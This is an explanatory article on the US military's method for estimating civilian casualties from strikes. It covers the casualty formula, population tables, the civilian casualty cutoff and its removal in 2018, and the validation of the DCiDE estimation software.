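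Analysts have two other ways to avoid a casualty estimate after level 4. They can account for a solid building between the bomb and the house, or ask the weaponeer to move the aimpoint. The Joint Chiefs note that moving the aimpoint sometimes allows a larger warhead, the same trade Air Force officials had expected from Bugsplat. A fuze that sets off the shell in the air is another option, especially for artillery. It spares buildings but makes the fragments more dangerous to anyone outside, so it helps only if civilians are indoors, as assumed.

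The science behind level 4 is also incomplete. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged in 2009, and again in 2015, that no one had characterised the effects of debris thrown by blast, though forces had seen in operations that it was a significant hazard to civilians. The 1 percent threshold precisely limits damage from the blast itself, but it is a less certain guide to the danger from flying masonry and glass.

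### Why a low result ends the analysis

A low result ends the analysis because the attack already meets the threshold, and further levels would only add restrictions. A pilot with a level 1 result can use whatever the aircraft is carrying. After level 4, the pilot needs a particular bomb and fuze, and the mission may fail if the right aircraft is not available or air defences block the approach. Targets with a civilian function and some environmental hazards need a casualty estimate even when the result is low. If a target has three aimpoints with results of 2 low, 3 low and 4 low, the whole target counts as 4 low.

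People can still be hurt when the estimate is "low." A person standing just outside the level 3 radius may have nearly a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. With twenty people standing there, that risk would mean almost two serious wounds on average, yet the analyst will not estimate any casualties. The real risk is usually smaller, because the tables assume the least accurate guidance system for each warhead and round the radii up. The Joint Staff simplified this a good deal in its 2009 briefing, where a table has "NO" under casualties for every level from 1 to 4. These levels limit the risk of casualties, but a commander who had seen only that slide might have thought they excluded it.

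### The casualty formula

Now suppose that the house is much closer and that no change of weapon, fuze or aimpoint will keep it out of the hazard area. The analyst goes on to level 5 and calculates a casualty estimate for each affected building:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is the fraction of people in the affected area whom the attack is likely to kill or injure. For people in a building, it is 1.0 if any part of the building lies within the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half. It is always 1.0 for people outdoors and for people inside a target that has a civilian function.

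A two-storey house measuring 60 by 40 feet has a total floor area of 60 × 40 × 2 = 4,800 square feet. If half of it is inside the hazard area, the affected area is 2,400 square feet, or 2.4 thousand. The population table, whose figures are also invented, lists 2 people per thousand square feet by day and 6 by night.

| Position of the house | By day | By night |
|---|---|---|
| Outer half of the radius only | 2.4 × 2 × 0.25 = 1.2, rounded up to 2 | 2.4 × 6 × 0.25 = 3.6, rounded up to 4 |
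| Any part in the inner half | 2.4 × 2 × 1.0 = 4.8, rounded up to 5 | 2.4 × 6 × 1.0 = 14.4, rounded up to 15 |

If there are several buildings, the analyst adds their results before rounding up. The total also includes any casualties predicted from a toxic cloud and any human shields who count as civilians. The worksheet has separate totals for day, night and special events, in the form "D:5, N:15". The "D:250, N:12" in the Tripoli example uses the same format, so its letters stand for day and night.

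The night estimate for the house depends on whether its nearest wall falls within the inner half of the weapon's radius. Suppose the weapon is a small one with a radius of 17.5 metres, and the house stands end-on to the aimpoint. If the nearest wall is 9 metres from the aimpoint, it is just outside the inner half and the estimate is 4. If the wall is 8 metres away, the estimate is 15. The casualty factor quadruples over that metre, although the danger to the people inside can hardly change that much.

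This jump occurs because the method replaces a gradual decline in danger with two steps. The casualty factor is 1.0 up to half the radius, 0.25 from there to the full radius, and zero beyond, whereas the curve in the 1980 nuclear study is smooth. The inner half of the radius covers a quarter of the circle's area, so if people were spread evenly over the circle in very small buildings, the average casualty factor would be 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.44. The errors at the steps may partly cancel out over a whole neighbourhood, but they can't for a single house, which is often what matters in a strike.

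The analyst's description of the buildings can have an even larger effect. The bomb in the earlier example has a level 4 radius of 44 metres for brick. If the same house stands end-on with its nearest wall 35 metres from the aimpoint, about half of it is inside the hazard area, all in the outer half of the radius, and the night estimate is 4. Farther down the street is a mud-brick house, for which the same bomb has a radius of 72 metres. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let analysts use the radius for the nearest building, use the radius for the weakest building, or assess each building separately. If an analyst applies the mud-brick radius to the whole street, the brick house is entirely inside the hazard area, its nearest wall is within the inner 36 metres, and the night estimate rises to 4.8 × 6 × 1.0 = 28.8, or 29.

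Both analysts have followed the rules. The Joint Chiefs recognise that the weakest-building approach can give a higher estimate, and they ask analysts to choose the approach that best fits the situation, apply it consistently and tell the commander what they assumed. Assessing each building separately is more accurate, but it takes longer and requires identifying what every wall is made of, which may not be possible from an overhead image.

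### Population tables

The number of people per thousand square feet comes from a population density table for the country or region. The blank form in the 2009 instruction lists about two dozen kinds of place, including apartments, schools, religious buildings, restaurants, foundries and stadiums. It divides single-family town houses into "Upper and Middle Class" and "Lower Class and Slum". Each kind of place has separate figures for day, night and special events, such as a religious holiday. The commands responsible for each part of the world had to maintain these tables, with help from the intelligence agencies. By 2015 they were requesting them from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre in Tennessee.

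Doubling the population density doubles the casualty estimate before rounding, so an analyst who puts a house in the wrong class may make a larger error than one who misjudges the hazard area by several metres. Even a correct density is only an average, so an analyst could not have used it to predict a gathering like the Hamudi family's in Basra.

Analysts are supposed to replace the table's figure when they have something better, such as a "pattern of life", a record of who comes and goes that observers build up over time. This partly answers Salon's criticism of the population figures used in 2003. The method showed the old statistics on the worksheet, where someone could question or update them, though it did not make them more accurate. Staff who had a drone over the target for a week could replace the figure, but they would probably use the table if they had only twenty minutes.

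The other inputs are also coarse. Analysts estimate how much of a building lies inside the hazard area to the nearest 5 percent, and the Joint Chiefs tell them not to account for the curve of the circle. For the example house at night, with a factor of 1.0, each 5 percent step changes the result by 1.44 casualties. These shortcuts make the method quick enough to work by hand, but they also make an estimate of 15 no more exact than "somewhere in the low teens", even before accounting for uncertainty in the population figures.

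### What the method leaves out

The hazard radius allows for the usual few metres of error in where a weapon lands. It does not cover weapon malfunctions, delivery errors such as releasing the bomb at the wrong place, or a pilot changing tactics during the attack.

The method also leaves out passers-by. Analysts must still count crowds that intelligence can foresee, and the Joint Chiefs give rush-hour traffic, a soccer game and a parade as examples. The exclusion is understandable, since analysts can't use a table to predict whether a car will turn the corner at the moment of impact. But leaving passers-by out can only lower the estimate. On a busy street the true number of people at risk will usually be higher, so someone has to watch the street until the last moment for people the estimate missed.

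Some exclusions apply only to certain weapons. The estimate does not cover the first round that artillery fires so observers can correct the aim, even though that round is the most likely to miss. Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, have no radii beyond level 3 because they leave unexploded bomblets and planners have few ways to limit the harm.

The tables also assume rolling ground and soft soil, which stop or absorb some of the fragments. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the hazard radius on flat, open ground can be significantly larger than the published one. This is a serious limitation for a method that American forces had been using in Iraq, much of which is flat. Commanders are supposed to consider the terrain along with the estimate, but the Joint Chiefs give no formula for correcting the radius.

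Jonathan Henry, a US Army captain, criticises the method more broadly in *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today's Collateral Damage Problem*. He argues that it suits stationary targets, such as buildings that show up clearly on satellite images, but cannot deal adequately with targets that move or appear suddenly. He also doubts that staffs could spend as much time on estimates in a large conventional war as they did in slower campaigns against insurgents.

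The second point is persuasive, because levels 3 and 4 require someone to measure distances and identify building types for every aimpoint. The first is a little too strong. Henry wrote after January 2020 but cites the 2012 edition, and the 2015 text has a procedure for moving targets. The analyst can draw a hazard radius around each civilian building along a vehicle's likely route, and the result is low if the vehicle will be between these circles when the weapon explodes. But this procedure assumes the weapon is about as accurate against a moving vehicle as against a fixed target. It also relies on someone's judgement of where the vehicle will be when the weapon arrives, so Henry is right that it is less dependable than an estimate for a building.

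### The revision of 2015

The 2015 edition drew on experience from Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and the campaign against Islamic State. It kept the five levels, the two thresholds and the casualty formula but changed several related rules.

| Subject | 2009 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided weapons at level 2 | Analyst compares the size of the target with the weapon's error | No such test |
| Direction of attack for guided bombs at level 4 | Required restriction | Optional recommendation |
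| Target with a civilian function | Everyone in the building counts | Only those in the part within the level 3 radius count |
| Age of imagery | 90 days, or 180 if nothing seems to have changed | Older than 90 days allowed if the analyst tells the commander of the added risk |
| Nearby chemical plant that the attack would spare | Analyst must request a prediction for a stray hit | Prediction optional, but the commander receives a warning |

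The change for targets with a civilian function can greatly alter the casualty estimate. Suppose 400 civilians work in a long ministry building, and a bomb aimed at one end has a hazard radius that covers a quarter of it. The 2009 worksheet would have counted all 400 unless intelligence had supplied a separate figure, while the 2015 worksheet would count about 100. The newer figure is more realistic if the far end of the building stays standing, but the older, cruder one left a margin in case that end collapsed.

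The Joint Chiefs also explained how timing could change the result. If the estimate was above the cutoff at night but not by day, the target could still count as low, with the restriction "Day attack only". With a cutoff of 10, the house with estimates of 5 casualties by day and 15 by night would count as low under that restriction. This rule gave staffs a reason to find the safer hour, which the law of war may require them to do anyway.

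Most of these changes gave commanders more freedom, but the reasons for some are clearer than for others. It makes sense to drop a long calculation about a chemical plant that the bomb will almost certainly not touch. It is less clear why setting a direction of attack became optional, since the Joint Chiefs repeated the test finding that most lethal effects occur ahead of the bomb. They may have made it optional because air defences or other conditions often prevented pilots from following the restriction. The edition says such conditions may make setting a direction impractical.

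Other changes adapted the method to local conditions. Analysts had to count tents as outdoor areas, because canvas does not stop fragments. They could ignore animal pens and irrigation ditches less than 3 metres wide, but not a karez, a type of underground water channel found in Afghanistan. The Joint Chiefs also changed the first of the five questions from "Can I PID the object" (positively identify it) to whether someone had established the identification. The new wording made it clearer that the analyst was checking someone else's work.

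### Analysts working by rule

In 2003 the Time Sensitive Targeting Team had learned collateral damage estimation on the job. By 2009 anyone producing an estimate was supposed to have passed a 40-hour course. The Joint Staff gave four of those hours to casualty estimation, eight to practical exercises and four to software. Students' casualty estimates had to come within 10 percent of the approved answer.

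The course made someone a trained analyst, but did not yet allow them to work on real strikes. They also needed local certification from the command they served, which checked that they understood the rules of engagement for the operation and could use the command's tools. The Joint Chiefs strongly encouraged commands to pair new analysts with experienced ones for at least 30 days. Anyone who made no estimates for twelve months had to certify again. (In the 2015 edition, a "qualified" analyst has passed the course and a "certified" one has local approval. The Joint Chiefs swapped the two terms in that edition, so other documents may use them the other way round.)

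The rules fixed the radii, the thresholds and the formula, so the analyst's freedom was now mostly in the inputs. Analysts still had to decide whether a shack was habitable, which class of housing a street belonged to, whether a wall would shield the people behind it, and whether last week's drone video was a better guide than the population table. The students on the course probably all worked from the same data, in which case the 10 percent standard could hardly test these decisions. On a real target, two careful analysts could produce estimates that differed by a factor of seven, as the brick house shows.

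The method was still considerably more accountable than a program whose equations only its engineers could examine, because a second analyst could go through the worksheet line by line, find the entry that had produced a surprising number and dispute it. The Joint Chiefs also required the staff to tell the commander, on the graphic or aloud, about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind any measures to reduce the harm. The usefulness of this briefing depended on how much the analyst chose to explain. "CDE 5 low, N:4" is a complete result under the method, but a commander who heard only that would not know that another permitted choice of radius gave 29.

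## The civilian casualty cutoff and who had to approve a strike

The casualty cutoff (NCV) was a number in an operation's rules of engagement that determined who could approve a strike. At level 5 of the standard method, the analyst compared it with the casualty estimate. If the estimate was at or below the cutoff, the result was "low" and the local strike approval authority could decide. If it was above the cutoff, the result was "high" and, under the 2009 instruction of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the decision belonged to the secretary of defense or the president unless orders had delegated it. For the brick house, which one analyst estimated at 4 casualties and another at 29, a cutoff of 10 would have let the local commander decide under the first estimate but required a decision from Washington under the second.

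### A threshold for approval

In an opinion article for the Los Angeles Times, McDonell (2017) called the cutoff a limit on how many innocent people each command could kill incidentally, and attributed its variation by region to politics. However, a command could exceed the limit with permission from above. In BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, a former senior military lawyer described the number as "a way of deciding who can approve the attack".

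Staffs applied the cutoff to each target separately, not to a whole campaign. With a cutoff of 10, a command could carry out ten strikes with estimates of 9 casualties each, and so expect 90 in all, without having to seek higher approval. Casualties included the injured as well as the dead, although officials and reporters usually spoke of deaths.

A strike below the cutoff could still be unlawful. Suppose the cutoff is 10, and a staff is considering bombing an apartment block where a lookout with a radio sits all day before walking home along an empty road. The estimate is 8 civilian casualties, so the local commander has the authority to approve the strike. It would still be unlawful, because eight civilian casualties are very likely excessive for killing one lookout, and even if they were not, the commander could wait and strike him on the road that evening.

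The same staff then finds a crew about to fire rockets at an airfield where several hundred troops are landing. Bombing the crew before it fires would cause an estimated 25 civilian casualties, and no smaller weapon would stop it. This strike is probably lawful, but the local commander isn't authorized to approve it. Raising the cutoff to 30 would give the local commander authority over both strikes, and lowering it to 5 would remove that authority for both. Neither change would make the strike on the lookout lawful or the strike on the rocket crew unlawful.

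Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer, told BuzzFeed News that neither law nor doctrine has a table of how many civilian casualties a tank or a command post is worth. But people who used the cutoff every day could see it as such a table. An intelligence official recalled asking members of a special operations drone team how they decided when too many civilians were present. A soldier answered, "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot." Taken literally, the answer leaves out proportionality, but the soldier may only have been describing the team's authority after others had weighed the target's value.

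A strike with a low casualty estimate could still need approval in Washington, because the 2009 instruction also treated a target as sensitive if attacking it could, for example, cause a political crisis or contaminate water. But the method did not limit a commander's right of self-defence, including when troops were under fire.

### The missed strike on Mullah Omar

Before the attacks of September 2001, American commanders had no preset cutoff for civilian casualties. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that proportionality was largely a judgement for the commander, and sometimes for the pilot or tank crew. He traced the change to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, when he was running a cell for Predator drone operations.

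The operators of an armed Predator drone spotted the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving his house in Kandahar with four other people. Lieutenant General Chuck Wald, the air commander, wanted to strike. A lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida objected that the four might be civilians, and Wald held back. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. The operators lost Omar's car, and American forces spent years looking for him.

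Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on cutoffs in advance. Gersten explained that with a cutoff of 6, a commander who saw four people beside the target could go ahead without first winning an argument about who they were. He said the main purpose was to quiet lawyers and other "second guessers". Drones had made the problem worse, because people in several headquarters could watch the same live video and had time to comment on it.

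Gersten recalled this about twenty years later and clearly still resented the lawyer's intervention. If he is right about the purpose, the cutoff began as a way to shorten deliberation, although its later defenders valued it for prompting more deliberation. It also invited a legal mistake from the start, because a lawyer who dropped an objection on the grounds that four was below the cutoff of six would have treated a rule about who could approve a strike as if it settled whether the strike was proportionate.

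### Thirty deaths in 2003

For the invasion of Iraq, commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any planned airstrike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than fifty such strikes, and all were approved. Gordon (2003) reported this in *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002*, a New York Times report that described an internal briefing by Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who had commanded the air war.

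Moseley's figure of fifty is about twice the number of high-estimate targets that Marc Garlasco and the Central Command official interviewed by Human Rights Watch remembered. Some targets may have needed several strikes, and Moseley may have counted urgent strikes that were never on the list of planned targets. Garlasco also recalled two refusals, which are harder to reconcile with the claim that all the proposed strikes were approved, unless Washington removed those targets before anyone formally proposed a strike.

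The threshold varies slightly between accounts. Garlasco said in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing* that planners could accept up to 29 deaths in a strike on Saddam Hussein but needed approval from Rumsfeld or President Bush at 30. In Gordon's report, commanders could still make the decision at exactly 30.

The journalist Andrew Cockburn, whom Business Insider quotes, concluded that approval from above was "pretty much pro forma" because officials made at least fifty requests and had none refused. That count also comes from Moseley, so it doesn't independently confirm Gordon's. Nor does the perfect approval rate show whether Rumsfeld examined each request closely or simply signed it. Planners had already taken most of the high-estimate targets off the list and would have had little reason to send Washington a strike they could not defend,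 so even a careful reviewer might have approved every request.

The rule brought civilian deaths to the attention of people, including the president, who would not otherwise have considered them strike by strike. But commanders could decide on their own whether to carry out a strike with an estimate of 25 civilian deaths.

### Afghanistan and the campaign against Islamic State

The 2009 instruction made the wartime threshold a standard part of the method, but left the number to be set for each operation. Defense Daily dates the term NCV to 2011, but the instruction already defines it. In May 2009 Senator John Kerry asked whether strikes in Afghanistan with high expected deaths still needed Washington's approval, and which officials gave it. Common Dreams' *How many civilian deaths are acceptable* (2009) reproduced the published reply, which was the word "deleted". In his question, Kerry put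 the 2003 threshold at 50 deaths, apparently confusing it with the number of strikes.

Later reports disclosed some of the cutoff values. According to BuzzFeed News, the cutoff in Afghanistan was as low as 1 during the surge of American troops, because officials feared a backlash over civilian deaths. In Iraq it had fallen from 30 to a reported 6. The cutoff could also depend on the target. Gersten recalled a cutoff of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

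The campaign against Islamic State began in 2014 with a cutoff of zero for most targets. Because analysts round the casualty estimate up, even a calculated 0.1 casualties became 1 and gave a high result. But most targets with a low result at levels 1 to 4 never received a casualty estimate, so a "zero" policy still allowed strikes that put civilians at some risk.

The cutoff also did not guarantee that no civilians would die. In March 2015 an American strike on a checkpoint in Hatra, in northern Iraq, probably killed four civilians, including a child. BuzzFeed News wrote that the strike had violated the threshold of zero. By the official definition, the four deaths alone would not show a violation, because the cutoff applied to the casualties that staff expected before a strike. The strike would have violated the threshold if staff had expected civilian casualties and not asked for approval.

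In April 2016 officials described looser rules in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). Several areas had a cutoff of up to 10 civilian casualties, and these areas shifted with the time, the location and the value of the targets. The riskiest missions needed White House approval. Defense Daily, however, dates the looser rules to the end of 2016. Both dates could be right if the cutoff rose in a few areas first and stayed at zero elsewhere.

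| Operation | Reported cutoff | Who decided above it |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Secretary of defense or president |
| Iraq, later years | 6 | Not public |
| Afghanistan, during the surge | As low as 1 | Not public |
| Islamic State, first phase | 0 for most targets | Head of Central Command, in Gersten's account |
| Islamic State, from 2016 | 5 or 10 in some areas | White House for the riskiest missions |

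Gersten, a deputy commander in this campaign in 2015 and 2016, gave the clearest account of what happened when a staff wanted to exceed the cutoff. If he needed a cutoff of 14 or 15, he asked his own commander, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who eventually told him to stop calling and go straight to Central Command. Gersten then woke its head, General Lloyd Austin, in the middle of the night. He said that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best.

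So the decision had moved down from the defense secretary and the president to Austin, the head of Central Command, who in practice handed it back to the officer who had called. Gersten added that when there was time for a discussion, it could take hours. The cutoff seems to have led to real debate over some deliberate strikes but little more than a phone call before some urgent ones. Even that call may have deterred some requests, since an officer with a weak case might hesitate to wake a four-star general, but no one has published a count of the requests that officers decided not to make.

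Other officers thought the low cutoff did harm. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued in Defense Daily that a standard of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. The former military lawyer in BuzzFeed News worried about announcing the cutoff, because militants who heard that American forces would not strike when civilians were present would have a reason to always travel with a woman and a child in the car. Both arguments are plausible, but neither man estimated how many lives were lost in this way to compare with the number the restriction saved.

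### Fitting a strike to the number

A fixed threshold gives planners a reason to adjust a strike until its estimate falls just below the threshold. The best evidence that they did so is Garlasco's account of early 2003, in which planners revised the attacks until most of the 300 high-estimate targets no longer needed approval from Washington. The 2015 rule on daytime attacks openly allowed one such adjustment.

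The legal duty of precaution calls for adjustments like these. Using a smaller bomb or striking at a safer hour protects civilians whether the planner wants to spare them or to avoid seeking approval from Washington. The threshold does harm if planners stop looking for ways to reduce casualties once their estimate falls below it.

It would be worse if a staff lowered the estimate without changing the strike. The method gives analysts enough freedom to do this, as the two estimates for the brick house show. An analyst under pressure could pick the permitted option that kept the decision local, without falsifying anything. There is no documented case of this, but an outsider would have trouble finding one because the worksheets are secret and each choice on them could be defended.

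AlterNet's *Why Do Airstrikes in Afghanistan Keep Killing Exactly 30 People?* (2009) suggested that the threshold had affected the death tolls of Afghan airstrikes, which news reports often gave as 30. The tolls are weak evidence of this. Witnesses and officials might well choose a round number like 30 when no one has an exact count. The tolls also describe the results of strikes, whereas planners would have been adjusting predictions, and the threshold of 30 came from the war in Iraq. A convincing test would need the planners' estimates. If planners were fitting strikes to a cutoff of 10, there should be unusually many estimates of 9 and 10 and few of 11 and 12. That pattern still would not show whether planners had changed the strikes or only the calculations.

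### Removal from doctrine in 2018

The Pentagon stopped using cutoffs in 2018. Its spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that it had removed them from doctrine because it "did not find them to be either effective or useful". The Pentagon called the change a lesson of the campaign against Islamic State but gave no figures on how the cutoffs had performed. Gersten's objection may be closer to what commanders thought. He said a number fixed in advance could not allow for the confusion and speed of combat, and that commanders train all their lives to make such judgements themselves.

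Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018, saw the end of the cutoff as a loss. She argued that a cutoff was a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about how many civilian casualties were acceptable in a particular war, since someone had to propose a number before the fighting and get someone senior to agree to it. Her argument holds despite Gersten's story about Austin, because that discussion would have taken place even if every later request to exceed the number was a formality.

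Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that civilians fared better when the cutoff was lower. A clear message from senior leaders could well have that effect, but the comparison is difficult because the cutoff for strikes against Islamic State rose as the fighting moved into crowded cities, where more civilians would probably have died under any rule. Woods also said he might have worried less about the removal of the cutoff if the military had a reliable way of learning from its mistakes.

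Garlasco, by contrast, thought the cutoff had served little purpose. In his experience, the Pentagon did not check predicted deaths against actual ones, so commanders were comparing the cutoff with an untested estimate. A cutoff also did not help when staff did not know who was inside a building. The general who approved a strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 did not know about the more than 100 civilians who died there and, according to the investigating officer, would have refused it if he had. Garlasco preferred a broader programme of training, tracking and investigation, which he said had replaced the cutoff. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) cites the cutoff as an example of how militaries turn legal and ethical judgements into numbers.

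Howard did not explain what now separates a low result from a high one at level 5. In 2021 the Pentagon was preparing a new policy on civilian harm, and Defense Daily reported that it was unclear whether officials would restore the cutoff or adopt a substitute without numbers. By then the instruction containing the standard method was classified, as the cutoffs had usually been. Even with the cutoff removed from doctrine, a president, a secretary of defense or a commander could still reserve certain strikes for higher approval in the rules for a particular war, with or without a number. The public record therefore shows that the Pentagon dropped the cutoff from the method, but not how the staff in a given operation decides which strikes to refer for higher approval.

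## Officially validated software and what validation means

When the Pentagon dropped the casualty cutoff in 2018, staffs kept the software that estimated casualties. The main program by then was DCiDE (the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool), which automates much of the standard method. The JTCG/ME validates such programs, mostly by testing how far a bomb throws metal and masonry rather than by comparing predicted casualties with the number of people who died. Casualty predictions also depend on how many people are within range.

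### From FAST-CD to DCiDE

In February 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the armed services to provide a standard estimation tool that the JTCG/ME had approved. They authorised two: FAST-CD, the former Bugsplat, and the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System (JADOCS). JADOCS was a general battle management system that could also be used for estimation. Staff could use it to overlay the no-strike list on imagery and orders to fire, which was especially useful for dynamic strikes, when they had little time to search the list.

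FAST-CD probably had less influence over an estimate in 2009 than Bugsplat had in 2003. Bugsplat calculated a footprint for each attack, but the 2009 rules required every estimate to use the radii in the JTCG/ME's tables and the hazard areas based on them. An analyst could presumably also show the commander a footprint, but not in place of the hazard area. Two analysts using different programs should therefore have drawn the same area around the same aimpoint.

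DCiDE took over sometime in the following decade. The 2015 edition of the standard method does not help date the change because it has no list of authorised tools. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, listed DCiDE among the JTCG/ME's current products in its report for fiscal 2018, so approval probably came between early 2009 and 2018. Work on the program may have begun earlier, since the 2009 list covered only tools that already had approval.

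The end of FAST-CD is harder to date. Its absence from DOT&E's 2018 list is weak evidence, because the list covered the JTCG/ME's own products and FAST-CD came from a different office. FAST-CD had presumably lost its authorisation by 2019, when an Air Force document quoted by Defense Daily said that "the joint community has mandated use" of DCiDE for kinetic weapons, those that do damage by physical force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021) listed only one estimation program, DCiDE, among the materials for the analysts' course.

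DCiDE now also works as part of a larger program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine (DIEE). DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, the chapter on the group in the test office's report for fiscal 2023, describes five steps that a user can carry out in it:

1. Locate the target on imagery and describe it.
2. Choose the weapon with the JTCG/ME's weaponeering software.
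3. Measure the target's coordinates precisely.
4. Estimate the collateral damage with DCiDE.
5. Produce the graphics and send them to the right databases.

With separate programs, someone has to copy the coordinates and the weapon from one to the next, and may mistype them. A single program avoids this, but it may also carry a wrong coordinate through all the later steps, so that the weapon, the hazard area and the graphic agree but are all in the wrong place. It also makes it easier for one person to be both the weaponeer and the CDE analyst. A staff doesn't have to merge the two jobs, but if it did, it would lose a chance for two people to disagree about the plan.

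DOT&E wrote in 2023 that users performed these steps "seamlessly", but the first version of DIEE's integrated weaponeering software arrived only in the fiscal 2025 updates, according to DOT&E's report for that year. The same updates aligned DCiDE with the 2024 edition of the standard method.

### What the software does and what the analyst enters

Public descriptions of DCiDE are short, but the casualty worksheet that the Joint Chiefs of Staff included in their 2015 instruction lists what an analyst working by hand has to supply. Together they suggest roughly this division of work:

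| Stage | Analyst | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Checks that someone has identified it, and marks the aimpoint or outline | Displays the imagery |
| Weapon | Selects the warhead and fuze from the weaponeer's plan | Looks up the hazard radius |
| Surroundings | Finds the homes, schools and other civilian objects | Draws the hazard area |
| Buildings | Enters each one's use, length, width, number of floors and share affected | Calculates the affected floor area |
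| People | Enters the population density, or better intelligence, and the casualty factor | Multiplies, adds up the buildings and rounds up |
| Result | Explains the assumptions to the commander | Produces the graphic |

DCiDE may make some entries for the analyst, for example by measuring a building on the image, but US Central Command told Defense Daily that such systems "require direct input from trained analysts". According to DOT&E's fiscal 2022 report, the finished graphic shows the strike approval authority the aimpoint and the hazard radii.

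All of these checks can miss a wrong entry. For example, the night estimate for the two-storey house was 15 casualties when part of the house lay close to the aimpoint. If the house really has three floors, the affected area is 3,600 square feet instead of 2,400, and the estimate becomes 3.6 × 6 = 21.6, or 22. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the program would not flag the error. An analyst looking straight down at a roof could easily miscount the floors, though the three-dimensional imagery in recent versions of DIEE should make this mistake rarer.

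Central Command also told Defense Daily that neither the instruction nor the method in it is "an algorithm or computer program". The method is not a computer program, since people can work through it with a ruler and a calculator. But much of it fits the ordinary definition of an algorithm as a fixed series of steps that leads from inputs to a result. The Joint Chiefs wrote in 2009 that the method "follows a rigid process".

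Central Command's statement is compatible with the Air Force's description of DCiDE as "mandated", because analysts required to use a particular program still choose most of what they enter. The Air Force document is harder to reconcile with the 2009 and 2015 instructions, which allowed analysts to work with or without an automated tool. The rule may have changed after 2015, or the Air Force may have meant only that anyone who uses software must use DCiDE.

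A single compulsory program is easier to keep up to date than several, which matters because the 2009 instruction required the JTCG/ME to publish new tables at least twice a year. But a laptop that has missed an update will calculate correctly with outdated radii, and a fault in the common program will affect every staff that uses it. When the services had two tools, a disagreement between them could have alerted someone to a problem.

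Software can also calculate shielding, the protection that a wall or another building gives to people behind it. Many mapping programs can show whether a wall stands between two points, but the Joint Chiefs warned in 2015 that such tools may not accurately reproduce the effects of a weapon and its fuze. For example, fragments from a bomb that bursts in the air may pass over a wall that would have stopped them if the bomb had burst on the ground. The JTCG/ME therefore has to approve any tool that analysts use to reduce a casualty estimate for shielding. Yet the Joint Chiefs also allowed analysts to judge shielding by eye once they were certified, which took a week's course and some local training.

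### Four ways to check a model

Officials usually speak of verification, validation and accreditation together, although each has a different purpose. Verification checks whether a program does what its designers intended. If a careful person with a calculator gets 15 for the house and DCiDE also gives 15, the match is evidence that the program was coded correctly, but not that it accurately predicts the effects of a bomb.

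Validation is checking a model against the physical world. Engineers might explode a bomb beneath a test building, measure where the pieces land and compare the distances with the model's predictions. Accreditation is an official decision that a model is good enough for a particular use. For instance, the JTCG/ME could accredit a tool for guided bombs with delayed fuzes but not for cluster munitions.

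Calibration means adjusting a model to fit the results of real strikes. If a hundred estimates predicted 400 casualties in total and investigators found 600, analysts would need to find which numbers in the method were too low and raise them. According to a 2018 study that Defense Daily quotes, no one had ever calibrated the standard method this way.

A tool can pass the first three checks and still be badly wrong about deaths. Suppose DCiDE's arithmetic is correct, tests have confirmed its hazard radius, and the JTCG/ME has accredited it for the bomb being used. Its night estimate for the two-storey house is 15 casualties. But the front line has moved, and families from other districts are now sleeping in the house, so the true density is 30 people per thousand square feet instead of 6. The bomb hits its aimpoint and the walls fall exactly as the model predicts. With the true density, the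 same formula gives 2.4 × 30, or 72 casualties.

Calibration could correct this error if it were consistent. If houses near front lines usually held five times as many people as the tables listed, a comparison with real strikes would reveal it. But calibration would not help with a single unexpected gathering, and it could mislead if analysts adjusted only the total. If the radii are too large and the population figures too small, the two errors may cancel out on average in one war but not in the next, where people live differently. To avoid this, investigators would need to record how many people were in each building, how many died, and how badly the building was damaged.

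In the American strike that killed more than 100 civilians in Mosul in March 2017, missing information mattered more than the model. The targets were two snipers on the second floor of a building. According to the Pentagon's account, reported by Defense Daily, a bomb with a delayed fuze killed them and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The planners did not make even an informal estimate just before the strike, because the snipers threatened Iraqi troops within 65 metres and earlier observation had suggested that civilians were probably not there. A DCiDE estimate would probably have been too low, because its population figure would have come from the same observation and the standard method leaves out secondary explosions.

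None of the first three checks shows a commander how wrong an individual estimate may be. For that, the staff would need a range, such as "between 5 and 40", alongside the figure of 15. DOT&E reported that in fiscal 2023 the JTCG/ME worked with the armed services and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on common standards for checking models and measuring their uncertainty. The JTCG/ME prepared standard documents for its next weaponeering program and for tools that predict the effects of lasers and microwaves. DOT&E did not mention DCiDE among these tools.

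### Bombs under buildings

The largest acknowledged gap in the physics was debris thrown out by blasts, which no one had characterised by 2015. The Department of Defense then added $4.534 million to its fiscal 2018 budget request for an "Enhanced Collateral Damage Methodology". DOT&E reported that in the same year researchers collected data on how fragments pass through walls of concrete blocks, a common material where American forces were fighting. The JTCG/ME planned to use the data to predict how much protection such walls give.

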